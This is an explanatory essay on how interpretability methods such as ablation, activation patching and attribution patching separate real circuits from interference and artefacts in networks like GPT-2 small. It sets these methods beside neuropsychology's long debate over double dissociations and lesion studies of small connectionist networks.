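# Telling mechanism from interference in neural networks: what ablation and attribution can and cannot show

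## What do ablation, patching and attribution measure, and what is interference?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the calculations inside it. It studies components, which are any parts of the network that a researcher can intervene on, from a single weight to a whole layer. Researchers use three main methods to find out what a component does. Ablation removes the component's contribution. Activation patching replaces its activity on one input with its activity on another. Attribution estimates how much the component contributes to the output, without removing anything. Researchers usually aim to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

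When a researcher ablates a component and the network's output changes, there are three possible explanations. The most obvious is that the network relies on a circuit that includes the component. The second is that the ablation disturbed interference without affecting any useful mechanism. Interference occurs when a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the activity that represents one property also affects the readings of others. The third is that the ablation put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, in which case the change in output is an intervention artefact and provides little evidence about normal operation. Neuropsychologists faced a similar difficulty when they inferred the organisation of the mind from brain damage, most famously through the double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite patterns of impairment.

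### The network and the running example

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text it keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers consist of several heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies information from the positions with the most weight. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Their neurons compute weighted sums and pass them through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

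After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and zero when it is one.

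One task serves as an example throughout. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues mainly measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name (here "Mary") minus the logit of the other name ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

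This is a narrower ability than predicting the next word. A model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank a third word above both, which is why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) put GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at only 79.7%. The measure is deliberately narrow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because it cancels out the effect of components that raise all names equally, and because contributions to the residual stream add up in it almost linearly. They also warn that if the network starts out strongly favouring the wrong name, any intervention that damages it indiscriminately will flatten its predictions and so improve the logit difference.

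### Removing activity and replacing it

The crudest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant. Zero ablation then removes that constant along with the information the component carries. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was why.

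Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same, so its effect depends on which set is used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that had three unrelated names instead of repeating "John". If they had averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, the average would still have encoded that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the network needs to solve the task.

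Resample ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input. Unlike a zero or an average, the replacement is activity the component actually produces.

Activation patching makes the same substitution between two chosen prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. The experimenter runs the network on both prompts, stores the activity, and then reruns it on one prompt with one component's activity replaced by its stored activity from the other. Noising puts corrupted activity into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks, and so whether the component's normal activity is necessary. (Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising and resample ablation as one technique.) Denoising puts clean activity into the corrupted run to test whether the behaviour returns, and so whether that activity is sufficient.

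Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple case in which noising and denoising the same component lead to different results. Suppose component C produces the answer only if it receives the right signals from both A and B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one doesn't change it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities. They differ because the residual stream carries information around the patched component, so the rest of the network always continues on the unpatched input.

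The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of patching. If the clean sentence is "John and Mary … John gave" and the corrupted one is "John and Mary … Mary gave", both repeat a name, and patching finds the components that respond to which name is repeated and where. If the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names instead, it repeats none, so patching also finds components that detect repetition. Patching measures only the effects of differences between the two prompts, so a component that signals only that some name should come next will show no effect in either experiment, although the network could hardly complete the sentence without it.

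### Estimating the effect without the intervention

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive when a model has a great many of them. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one calculation. Write a for the component's activity on the first prompt, a′ for its activity on the second, and M for the output measure, such as the logit difference. The true effect of the swap is M(a′) − M(a). The estimate is

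∇M(a) · (a′ − a),

that is, the gradient of the output measure with respect to the component, times the change in activation. A single backward pass, the same procedure that training uses to compute gradients, supplies the gradients for every component at once.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the swapped value. For example, a ReLU neuron might output its input minus 1 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. If a swap raises the input from 0.5 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 2. But the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. The estimate can fail in a similar way for attention heads. *AtP* (2024) traced some of the method's false negatives to heads whose attention is saturated, with almost all the weight on one position, so that small changes have no effect but large ones do.

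*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation between estimated and measured effects, with an R² of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced the main source of error to the nonlinear layers downstream of the component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on GPT-2. Researchers can therefore measure a few suspicious components exactly and use estimates for the rest. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the result of the patch, so any doubt about what that result means would remain.

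### The circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, asking at each step which heads fed the heads they had already found. They used path patching, a refinement of patching that lets a swap affect the output only along chosen routes. They identified 26 attention heads in seven classes.

Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads also detect the repetition, but by a different mechanism that uses previous token heads, which record the preceding token at each position. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name mover heads also attend to names but lower the names' logits, which may limit the loss from confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads take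 over the copying when researchers knock out the name movers.

Wang and colleagues also had evidence for these roles besides ablation. To check that name movers copy names in general, they multiplied the residual stream at a name by the heads' weights and looked at which tokens scored highest. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

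They then mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two behaved similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of as much as 3.09 between their logit differences, nearly the size of the original effect, which showed that the circuit was missing something important.

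The IOI circuit is an old result, but researchers still use it as a benchmark. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people found it by hand and tested groups of heads together. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) are more hesitant to speak of "the" IOI circuit, and cite work in which it fails on some harmless inputs.

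### Interference in a pentagon

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents one recognisable property of the input. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store more than two features in it if it tolerates some overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active, but it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

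Suppose a network represents five features as unit vectors in a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read how active a feature is, the network takes the dot product of the current activity with that feature's vector. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1. Its two neighbours read 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the other two read −0.809, the cosine of 144 degrees. These four readings are interference, because the task doesn't require any connection between the features.

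A ReLU removes the negative readings. A negative bias, a constant subtracted before the ReLU, can remove the positive ones too, but it also lowers the reading of the feature that is really there:

| Readout | Active feature | Each neighbour | Each of the other two | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1.50 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, bias −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.06 |
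| ReLU, bias −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The largest bias reduces the neighbours' readings to zero, but it also reduces the true reading by almost a third, and a feature active at less than 0.309 reads as zero too.

Interference is worse when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are active, each reads 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, while feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each and reads 0.618. After a bias of −0.309 and a ReLU, only feature 2 remains, so the output omits both features that were present and includes one that was absent. Superposition is useful only because features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is independently absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs.

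The same overlap can make an ablation's result misleading. Suppose that only feature 3 is active, and a researcher ablates feature 1 by deleting the part of the activity that lies along feature 1's direction. The reading of feature 3 drops from 1 to 0.345, even though feature 1 was inactive. Someone who saw only that drop could reasonably conclude that feature 3 depends on feature 1.

The overlaps can also be viewed as connections. Multiplying the matrix that stores the features by the matrix that reads them gives the effective connection, or virtual weight, between each pair of features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the toy network as a set of simple circuits, each of which should pass one feature through unchanged. They call the connections between different features interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language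 model* also found such weights in a trained transformer.

The pentagon may be specific to the toy model. Elhage and colleagues thought its tidy geometry was partly an accident of their set-up, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that other training objectives and correlated features produce other shapes. Some quantities in real language models lie along curves or occupy several dimensions, so a single direction does not describe them well. The arithmetic of overlap applies whatever the shape, as long as features share dimensions and the network reads them by dot products.

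### States that no input produces

An intervention can produce an artefact even when features don't overlap, because it can put the network in an unfamiliar state. Zero ablation carries the clearest risk, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpretability, describes it as out of distribution by construction. Swapping in real activity is safer but can still produce an unfamiliar state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a circle to show why in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, one state may sit at its rightmost point and another at its top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point 1.41 from the centre, which is outside anything the network normally encounters even though both coordinates came from natural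 states.

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a unit that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to check by hand. It has three ReLU units, and it assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive and to class B otherwise. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first or the second unit, and no natural input of either class activates the third. They took an input of class B and added the average difference between the two classes, a common way of testing whether a direction encodes a distinction. The sum rose from 0 to 0.5 and the network switched its answer to A, as the hypothesis predicted, but the entire increase came from the third unit. On another input of class B, the same addition worked through the first unit, as a natural example of A might. Because the answer was A both times, the two cases could be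 distinguished only by examining the individual units.

Some departures from the natural range are harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the unusual part of the activity, that layer's output is the same as it would have been without it. Grant and colleagues found departures in all three widely used intervention methods they examined, and they stress that this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. Researchers can correctly conclude from an experiment that a direction can change the answer, but still be wrong about how the network normally reaches it.

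## What can brain damage show about separate mental functions?

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage partly to learn how undamaged minds work. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the two may depend on different parts of the mind. Researchers who ablate parts of a neural network reason in much the same way, but neuropsychologists can't choose where the damage falls, undo it, or try a different lesion on the same brain. They have argued for decades about which patterns of impairment are evidence for separate mental functions and what else could produce them.

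### Why one pattern of loss is weak evidence

An association is a pair of deficits that occur together. Suppose many patients who can't recognise faces also can't see colours. Both abilities might depend on one function. But they might instead depend on separate functions in neighbouring brain areas, so that a stroke that destroys one usually destroys the other. Davies points out in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that the association would then be due to anatomy and would not be evidence about how the mind is organised.

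A single dissociation, in which a patient fails one task and passes another, does not by itself show that the tasks depend on separate functions, because the failed task may simply be harder. Chater and Ganis (1991) give the analogy of people who can walk normally but hardly run, because running demands more of the same lungs and muscles. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

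Experiments on rats had already shown that a single dissociation can be misleading. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was. Lesions of up to 50% did not affect the habit of running a simpler maze. A rat with a 30% lesion would therefore show a clear dissociation between the two mazes, although no region of the cortex was specifically responsible for the complex one.

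Lashley also found specialised areas. Rats lost a habit of telling light from dark only after damage to the visual cortex. That damage also abolished the maze habit, but so did damage of equal size anywhere else. Blindness didn't explain the loss of the maze habit, because trained rats kept the habit after being blinded, and rats that had learned the maze blind still lost it when their visual cortex was removed. So an area can have a specific role in one ability and a general role in another.

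### Teuber's argument

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber took up this problem for the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Damage to both lobes impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight, and he wanted to know whether the lobes served vision in particular. Showing that the same patients could still tell things apart by touch wouldn't be enough. As with Lashley's mazes, vision might just be the more fragile of two abilities that both depended on the temporal lobes.

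Teuber's answer was to look for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who showed the reverse pattern. Patient A, with temporal damage, fails only the visual task, and patient B fails only the touch task. Teuber called this pattern a double dissociation. B's failure shows that touch isn't simply the more robust ability, and B's success shows that the visual task doesn't depend on the area damaged in B. The same reasoning applies to touch with the patients exchanged.

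Teuber granted Lashley that any large lesion might have a general effect that depends on its size and a specific effect that depends on its location. A double dissociation is useful because a general effect alone would not make the two patients fail different tasks. Teuber went further and wrote that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Later writers rejected that phrase. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically from the evidence, and later defended the argument as a pragmatic one.

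### Patients HM and KF

From the 1960s, researchers in the new field of cognitive neuropsychology applied Teuber's pattern to components of the mind instead of areas of the brain. They usually dropped his requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. Davies describes one of their early successes, a pair of patients with opposite memory problems.

The dominant theory at the time held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory well. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. According to the theory, the operation had removed something that long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory.

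Patient KF did not fit the theory that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After a severe head injury damaged the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, KF could recall only the first of two spoken digits, yet learned new pairs of words as well as a healthy person. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Shallice, he told her that it was theoretically impossible. They later published it together, and the evidence came to favour theories with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

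KF's case alone counted heavily against the old theory. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater points out that even a single dissociation is strong evidence when a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. HM's case answered the objection that repeating digits is simply harder than learning word pairs. If it were, HM should have had trouble with the digits first.

### What the inference assumes

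Drawing conclusions about healthy minds from these patients requires three assumptions, which Davies takes mainly from Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart. One is modularity, the assumption that the normal mind consists of components that work somewhat independently. These components can still interact, as the parts of a stereo system do.

Another assumption is subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency. Damage can remove or impair components and their connections but can't add new ones, and the surviving components work as before as far as they can. A patient who finds a way around a deficit doesn't necessarily violate this assumption, since the workaround may use old components in a new way, but genuine reorganisation would. Lashley described patients who had lost half of their field of view and came to fix their gaze with a new point on the retina, which then became sharper than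 the normal centre of vision. Someone who reasoned by subtraction from such a patient would misunderstand how a healthy eye works.

The final assumption, universality, is that all healthy people have the same components arranged in the same way. Without it, HM's and KF's memories might have been organised differently from birth, and we could infer nothing about a shared design from their opposite deficits. Caramazza also concluded that even if everyone starts with the same architecture, injuries differ from patient to patient, so averaging the scores of a group with the same diagnosis can produce a profile that matches no individual patient. The field therefore relied heavily on single cases.

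Researchers who ablate a language model have some advantages over those who study brain damage. They can make both lesions in copies of the same network, so universality holds by construction, and the network doesn't relearn anything after the damage unless they train it again. Subtractivity can still fail, because an ablation can produce intervention artefacts, and modularity is usually what the researchers are trying to test.

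### Two opposite patients with the same damaged system

Teuber's second patient was supposed to rule out explanations based on difficulty. Shallice showed in 1988 that whether it does depends on how one defines a double dissociation. He supposed that a single system performs both tasks and that damage reduces a resource the system needs. A task's score never rises as the resource shrinks, but scores on different tasks may fall at different rates.

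Suppose that task I tolerates mild damage and then collapses, while task II declines steadily. Patient A has 80% of the resource left and patient B has 30%. The scores, invented for illustration, might be:

| Patient | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95 | 75 |
| B | 30% | 5 | 30 |

Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same system can appear to show a double dissociation. Patient A does better on task I than on task II, while patient B, who has more damage, shows the opposite pattern. Shallice calls this a resource artefact.

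Patient A scores higher than patient B on both tasks, 95 to 5 on task I and 75 to 30 on task II. Shallice therefore compared the patients with each other on each task instead of comparing each patient's two scores. His test requires each patient to outscore the other on one task. No single system of the kind he described can produce this crossover, because one patient must have at least as much of the resource as the other. More of the resource never lowers a score, so that patient does at least as well on both tasks.

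HM and KF easily meet this criterion, because HM could repeat far more digits than KF, and KF could learn new material that HM could not.

Researchers often used a different criterion, which required each patient to score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. This doesn't guarantee a meaningful crossover. Suppose the normal range starts at 80, A scores 95 on task I and 79 on task II, and B scores 50 and 81. Both patients meet the criterion, but the two-point gap on task II could easily be measurement error, and without it A does at least as well as B on both tasks. For the crossover to be meaningful, the differences between the patients have to be statistically significant. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) found another problem with conventional criteria, which very often detected a dissociation in patients who were equally impaired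 on both tasks.

The crossover argument also needs a stronger universality assumption than the one above. Both patients must have the same components, and their scores must also fall along the same curves. If B had been exceptionally good at task II before the injury, B might still score 80 on it with 30% of the resource, beating A's 75 and creating a crossover with only one system.

### Explanations that survive the crossover

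Even an extreme double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks depend on entirely separate systems. It can come from a very small difference between systems that share almost everything. Chater gives the example of digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both people digest both foods with the same organs, and only a few chemical processes differ.

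It's also possible that the tasks share every component. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a system that names shapes by passing them through two modules in turn. Naming any rectangle or oval requires both modules, but rectangles are easier for the first module and ovals for the second. Mild damage to the first module therefore leaves a patient able to name only rectangles, while mild damage to the second leaves a patient able to name only ovals. This crossover correctly shows that the system has more than one part, but it would be wrong to conclude that one module is for rectangles and the other for ovals.

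Shallice gave an example of a system with no distinct parts, the visual cortex's continuous map of the field of view. One patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and be blind at 15 degrees, while another had the reverse problem. Their damage is in different places, but it would be odd to call seeing at 9 degrees and seeing at 15 degrees separate faculties. Some quantities in language models lie along curves, so lesions at two points on such a curve could also falsely suggest separate functions.

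Chater adds that tasks can differ in which substitutes are available after damage. People normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, they can pick fruit with the left but can't write. With injured legs, they can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the same limbs, so the double dissociation comes entirely from the available substitutes. Substitutes also matter in ablation experiments. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup name mover heads that compensate when the name mover heads are ablated.

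### Reversed association

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also objected to the usual assumption that a variable can affect one process or task selectively, which they thought most psychologists no longer believed. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which they defined as any non-monotonic relation between two tasks. In such a relation, scores on the two tasks rise together over one comparison and move in opposite directions over another.

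This takes at least three conditions, which could be three patients, three lesions or three levels of difficulty. For example:

| Condition | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 |

From condition 1 to condition 2, the scores on both tasks rise. From condition 2 to condition 3, the score on task I rises again but the score on task II falls. Suppose that a single process underlies both tasks, and that each score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the process becomes more efficient. Since the score on task I rises steadily from condition 1 to condition 3, the efficiency of the process must also change in one direction across the three conditions. The score on task II should then do the same, but it rises and then falls, so at least one more process must be involved.

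This method's advantage over the crossover is that researchers don't need to know in advance whether more of a process helps or harms a task. Shallice's argument assumes that more of it never harms either task. If more of a single process improved task I and worsened task II, two patients with different amounts of it would show a perfect crossover. This is a concern in neural networks, where removing GPT-2's negative name mover heads, for instance, may well improve performance on the task they take part in.

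The test still assumes that performance on each task changes in a consistent direction as a process increases. If people do best on a task at a middling level of some process, that process alone could produce a reversed association. Dunn and Kirsner returned to the subject in 2003 with *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, published in the journal *Cortex* along with several replies. One reply, Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence*, set out which theories a reversed association excludes under different assumptions. A reversed association excludes a single process if performance on both tasks changes in a consistent direction.

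A reversed association between two tasks doesn't show that the processes behind them are independent, although Dunn and Kirsner claimed it did. Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample in which one process completely determines the other. The efficiency of the first process is p, and that of the second is −p². Task I's score is their sum, p − p², while task II depends on p alone. As p goes from 0.2 to 0.5, task I rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and task II rises with it. As p goes on to 0.8, task I falls back to 0.16 while task II keeps rising, so the association reverses.

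Dunn and Kirsner regarded two processes as equivalent to one if either determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disagreed because two processes can be different even when they always vary together. The dispute is partly about what to count as a process. On either view, the test supports a conclusion about how many processes there are, but not about what each one does. Henson, in a 2011 reply to Sternberg's work on modularity, defended a similar use of non-monotonic relations as evidence for more than one module, provided that the measurements are monotonic.

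### Proof or best explanation

Glymour approached the field as a problem in the theory of learning. Suppose a researcher sees an endless series of patients and eventually meets every possible combination of lost and spared abilities. Glymour asked whether any method would let the researcher settle permanently on the correct diagram of the normal mind, and his answer depends on what brain damage does.

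If damage removes whole components or connections, the prospects for inferring how mental functions are organised from patients' deficits are fairly good. A system with two inputs, heard and written words, and two outputs, speech and writing, can have four abilities: repeating a word, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. If all four pass through one central module, no lesion can remove just one of them. For instance, cutting the path from heard words removes both repetition and dictation, and destroying the central module removes all four abilities. A patient who has lost only dictation therefore rules out this design. Glymour agreed with Caramazza that what matters is which profiles of lost and spared abilities occur, whether they are called associations or dissociations. Some designs still can't be distinguished, because a single component can always be replaced by a chain of components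 that fail together.

The structure is harder to identify if damage can be partial, as Shallice supposed. Dictation might demand more of the central module than the other three abilities do. Mild damage to that module would then remove dictation alone, so losing only dictation would no longer rule out the simple design. Glymour called identifying the structure from such evidence "hopeless" unless researchers know beforehand which abilities demand the most from each component. He thought the field needed much better evidence about those demands, not that it was a waste of time.

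Guy Van Orden and two colleagues raised a different doubt in 2001. Patients rarely have one perfectly isolated deficit. A researcher who believes in separate modules can dismiss a patient who doesn't fit as an impure case and look for a purer one, but the criteria for purity and the list of proposed modules both keep growing. Goldberg had already called the inference from strong dissociations to modules circular in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* (1995). Ramminger, Peper and Wendt observe in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) that a partial loss of function can count for or against modularity, depending on one's prior beliefs. They think double dissociations are also compatible with viewing the brain as a network.

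Davies replied that many of these criticisms attack a rule that the field never adopted. He found few texts in which neuropsychologists clearly claimed that a double dissociation entails separate modules. In his view, they were inferring the best available explanation, as other scientists do, while accepting that it might be wrong. The evidence then only has to change how probable the competing theories are, so it's no objection that other explanations are possible, and Glymour's demand for a method that is sure to find the true structure is too strict.

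This account of what the evidence can support is convincing, but it is slightly generous about the history. Teuber wrote of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that his colleagues had begun to treat the inference almost as a matter of logic.

Davies used Bayes' theorem to show that the strength of the evidence from a double dissociation depends on how much more probable it would be with two systems than with one. In his example, the brain has only two locations. If one system does both tasks, he assumes a probability of 0.001 that two patients will show a double dissociation. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to have separate locations or to both be spread over the whole brain. With separate locations, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' lesions are in different places and zero when they are in the same place, which averages 0.05 if those two cases are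 equally likely. With both systems spread over the whole brain, the probability is again 0.001. The overall probability with two systems is the average of 0.05 and 0.001, which is 0.0255, or 25.5 times the probability with one system.

That can be strong evidence, but not decisive. If other findings had made a single system 100 times as probable as two systems, it would still be about four times as probable afterwards. If brain scans show that the lesions are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5, which gives some support to Teuber's original requirement. But this increase depends on the two systems having the same locations in both patients. If they were equally likely to have swapped places, knowing where the lesions are would add nothing.

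Davies's reply still faces Glymour's difficulty. To estimate how often a single system would produce a double dissociation, researchers must know how much each task demands of that system, and Glymour said they lacked this knowledge. Van Orden's complaint also still partly applies, because the calculation is meaningful only if researchers decide what counts as a double dissociation before they see the patients. Davies chose his probabilities for illustration, and nobody can measure them by injuring people at random. With an artificial network, researchers can damage thousands of copies and count the results.

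## Can a network without separate parts show a double dissociation?

Since the late 1970s, psychologists have lesioned artificial neural networks to find out whether a double dissociation can arise in a system with no separate parts. Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. They have one layer each of input, hidden and output units, and each unit sends its activity to every unit in the next layer. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Designers don't build separate routes for different tasks into these networks, so a double dissociation can't be due to built-in modules.

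Wood in 1978 and Sartori in 1988 both reported patterns that looked like dissociations. Shallice was not persuaded, because their networks were so small that single units had a large effect. He wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network, one where no single unit or connection has much influence.

### Single units in small networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs on a rule with exceptions. The input was a string of eight binary digits. The network normally had to copy the string, but if the first four digits were all 0 or all 1, it also had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 followed the exception, which they called the sub-rule. They then damaged the trained network in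 various ways, and some of the strongest effects came from removing a single unit or connection:

| Removed | Errors on the rule | Errors on the sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two units form a double dissociation, and so do the two connections. Both pairs even pass Shallice's crossover test, since each damaged network does better than the other on one of the two tasks. The network had only about twice as many hidden units as the task required, and Bullinaria and Chater thought a few units had a large influence on the output without performing any identifiable function on their own. They did not conclude that the network had a module for each task.

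They also found that a standard significance test made such patterns seem rarer than they were. Among 10,000 untrained networks with random weights, 85 showed a dissociation that should occur, according to the test, less than once in 10,000 cases. This is probably because the test treated errors as independent, whereas a single unit affects many strings at once.

*Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) repeated the experiment with 20 networks and also examined what the hidden units responded to. In one network, three units responded specifically to sub-rule strings, and removing any of them mainly impaired the sub-rule. Ten others each encoded a single digit of the input, and removing almost any one of them mainly impaired the rule. So in this network the dissociations did reflect specialisation the units had acquired in training.

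The dissociations were still an imperfect guide to that specialisation. In a second task, classifying logical arguments, removing one unit caused errors only on "if … then" problems. The unit also responded to "not both … and" problems, which the damaged network still solved perfectly. A component may therefore take part in a task even if removing it doesn't affect performance on that task.

### What happens in larger networks

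Bullinaria and Chater later published a larger study in 1995, and Bullinaria (2005) reviewed and extended it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The main network in the 2005 chapter had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. It learned 200 regular items, which followed consistent mappings from input to output, and 20 irregular items, whose outputs were random. Half the items of each kind appeared 20 times as often in training as the other half.

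Regular items have an advantage because training on one also improves performance on others. In Bullinaria's earlier reading network, practice on "dint" improved performance on "tint", because the same changes to the weights suited both words. Practice on "pint" made performance on "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" made little difference. A network therefore learns regular items sooner than irregular ones of the same frequency, and frequent items sooner than rare ones.

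The same advantage protects these items from damage. An output counts as correct once the total input to its unit passes a threshold. If the network learns an item early, that total keeps moving away from the threshold until training stops, so it takes more damage to push the total back across.

Bullinaria and Chater removed random hidden units, removed random connections, shrank all the weights by the same factor, and added noise to the weights. All four kinds of damage had similar effects. Damage to small networks could produce dissociations in either direction, but as the number of hidden units increased, the double dissociations became single ones. In large networks, damage always impaired performance more on irregular items than on regular items of the same frequency.

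Bullinaria explained this with what we can call the contribution ratio. Each hidden unit j contributes its activity a multiplied by its connection weight w to the total input of an output unit. The ratio is that contribution divided by the total:

C = wⱼaⱼ / Σₖ wₖaₖ

The ratio C is a simple kind of attribution, since it requires only weights and activity. It also gives the exact immediate effect of removing the unit, which reduces the total to (1 − C) times its former value.

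Suppose the total is 3, which makes the output about 0.95. If one unit contributes 0.03 of this, its ratio is 0.01, and removing it barely changes the output. But the total of 3 could also be the sum of 9 from one unit and −6 from all the others combined. That unit's ratio is 3, and without it the total falls to −6 and the output to nearly zero. Whenever the ratio is above 1, removing the unit reverses the sign of the total.

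Bullinaria compared 10,000 contribution ratios from a network with 30 hidden units and one with 100. In the smaller network, many contributions were much larger than the total, so removing units could make performance on individual items fluctuate wildly. Very few contributions exceeded the total in the larger network. To avoid these small-network artefacts, Bullinaria recommended using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires, which is far more than the 16 in the networks above.

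Large networks may still contain modules despite these results. Bullinaria and Chater had pointed out in 1993 that random damage would rarely reveal them. They imagined a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 others. If a lesion removes 20 of the 400 units at random, it has only about a 0.3% chance of missing all the division units. Larger lesions are even less likely to be selective. So if random lesions produce no double dissociation, the network may have no modules, or the lesions may have hit all of them.

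### When frequency masks regularity

In 1993 Marchman reported a result that seemed to contradict all this. Damage to a network with 45 hidden units, trained to produce the past tenses of English verbs, impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones. Marchman described this as an effect of regularity, but Bullinaria argued that it was an effect of frequency, because irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones in the training data. His own network showed the same reversal when he compared its frequent irregular items with its rare regular ones.

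Bullinaria could produce a dissociation in either direction by varying the frequency ratio of regular and irregular items over five orders of magnitude. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly impaired regular items and heavy damage mostly impaired irregular ones. That reversal alone could be a resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates, and Bullinaria obtained a true crossover in a network with 100 hidden units by choosing the right amount of each type of damage.

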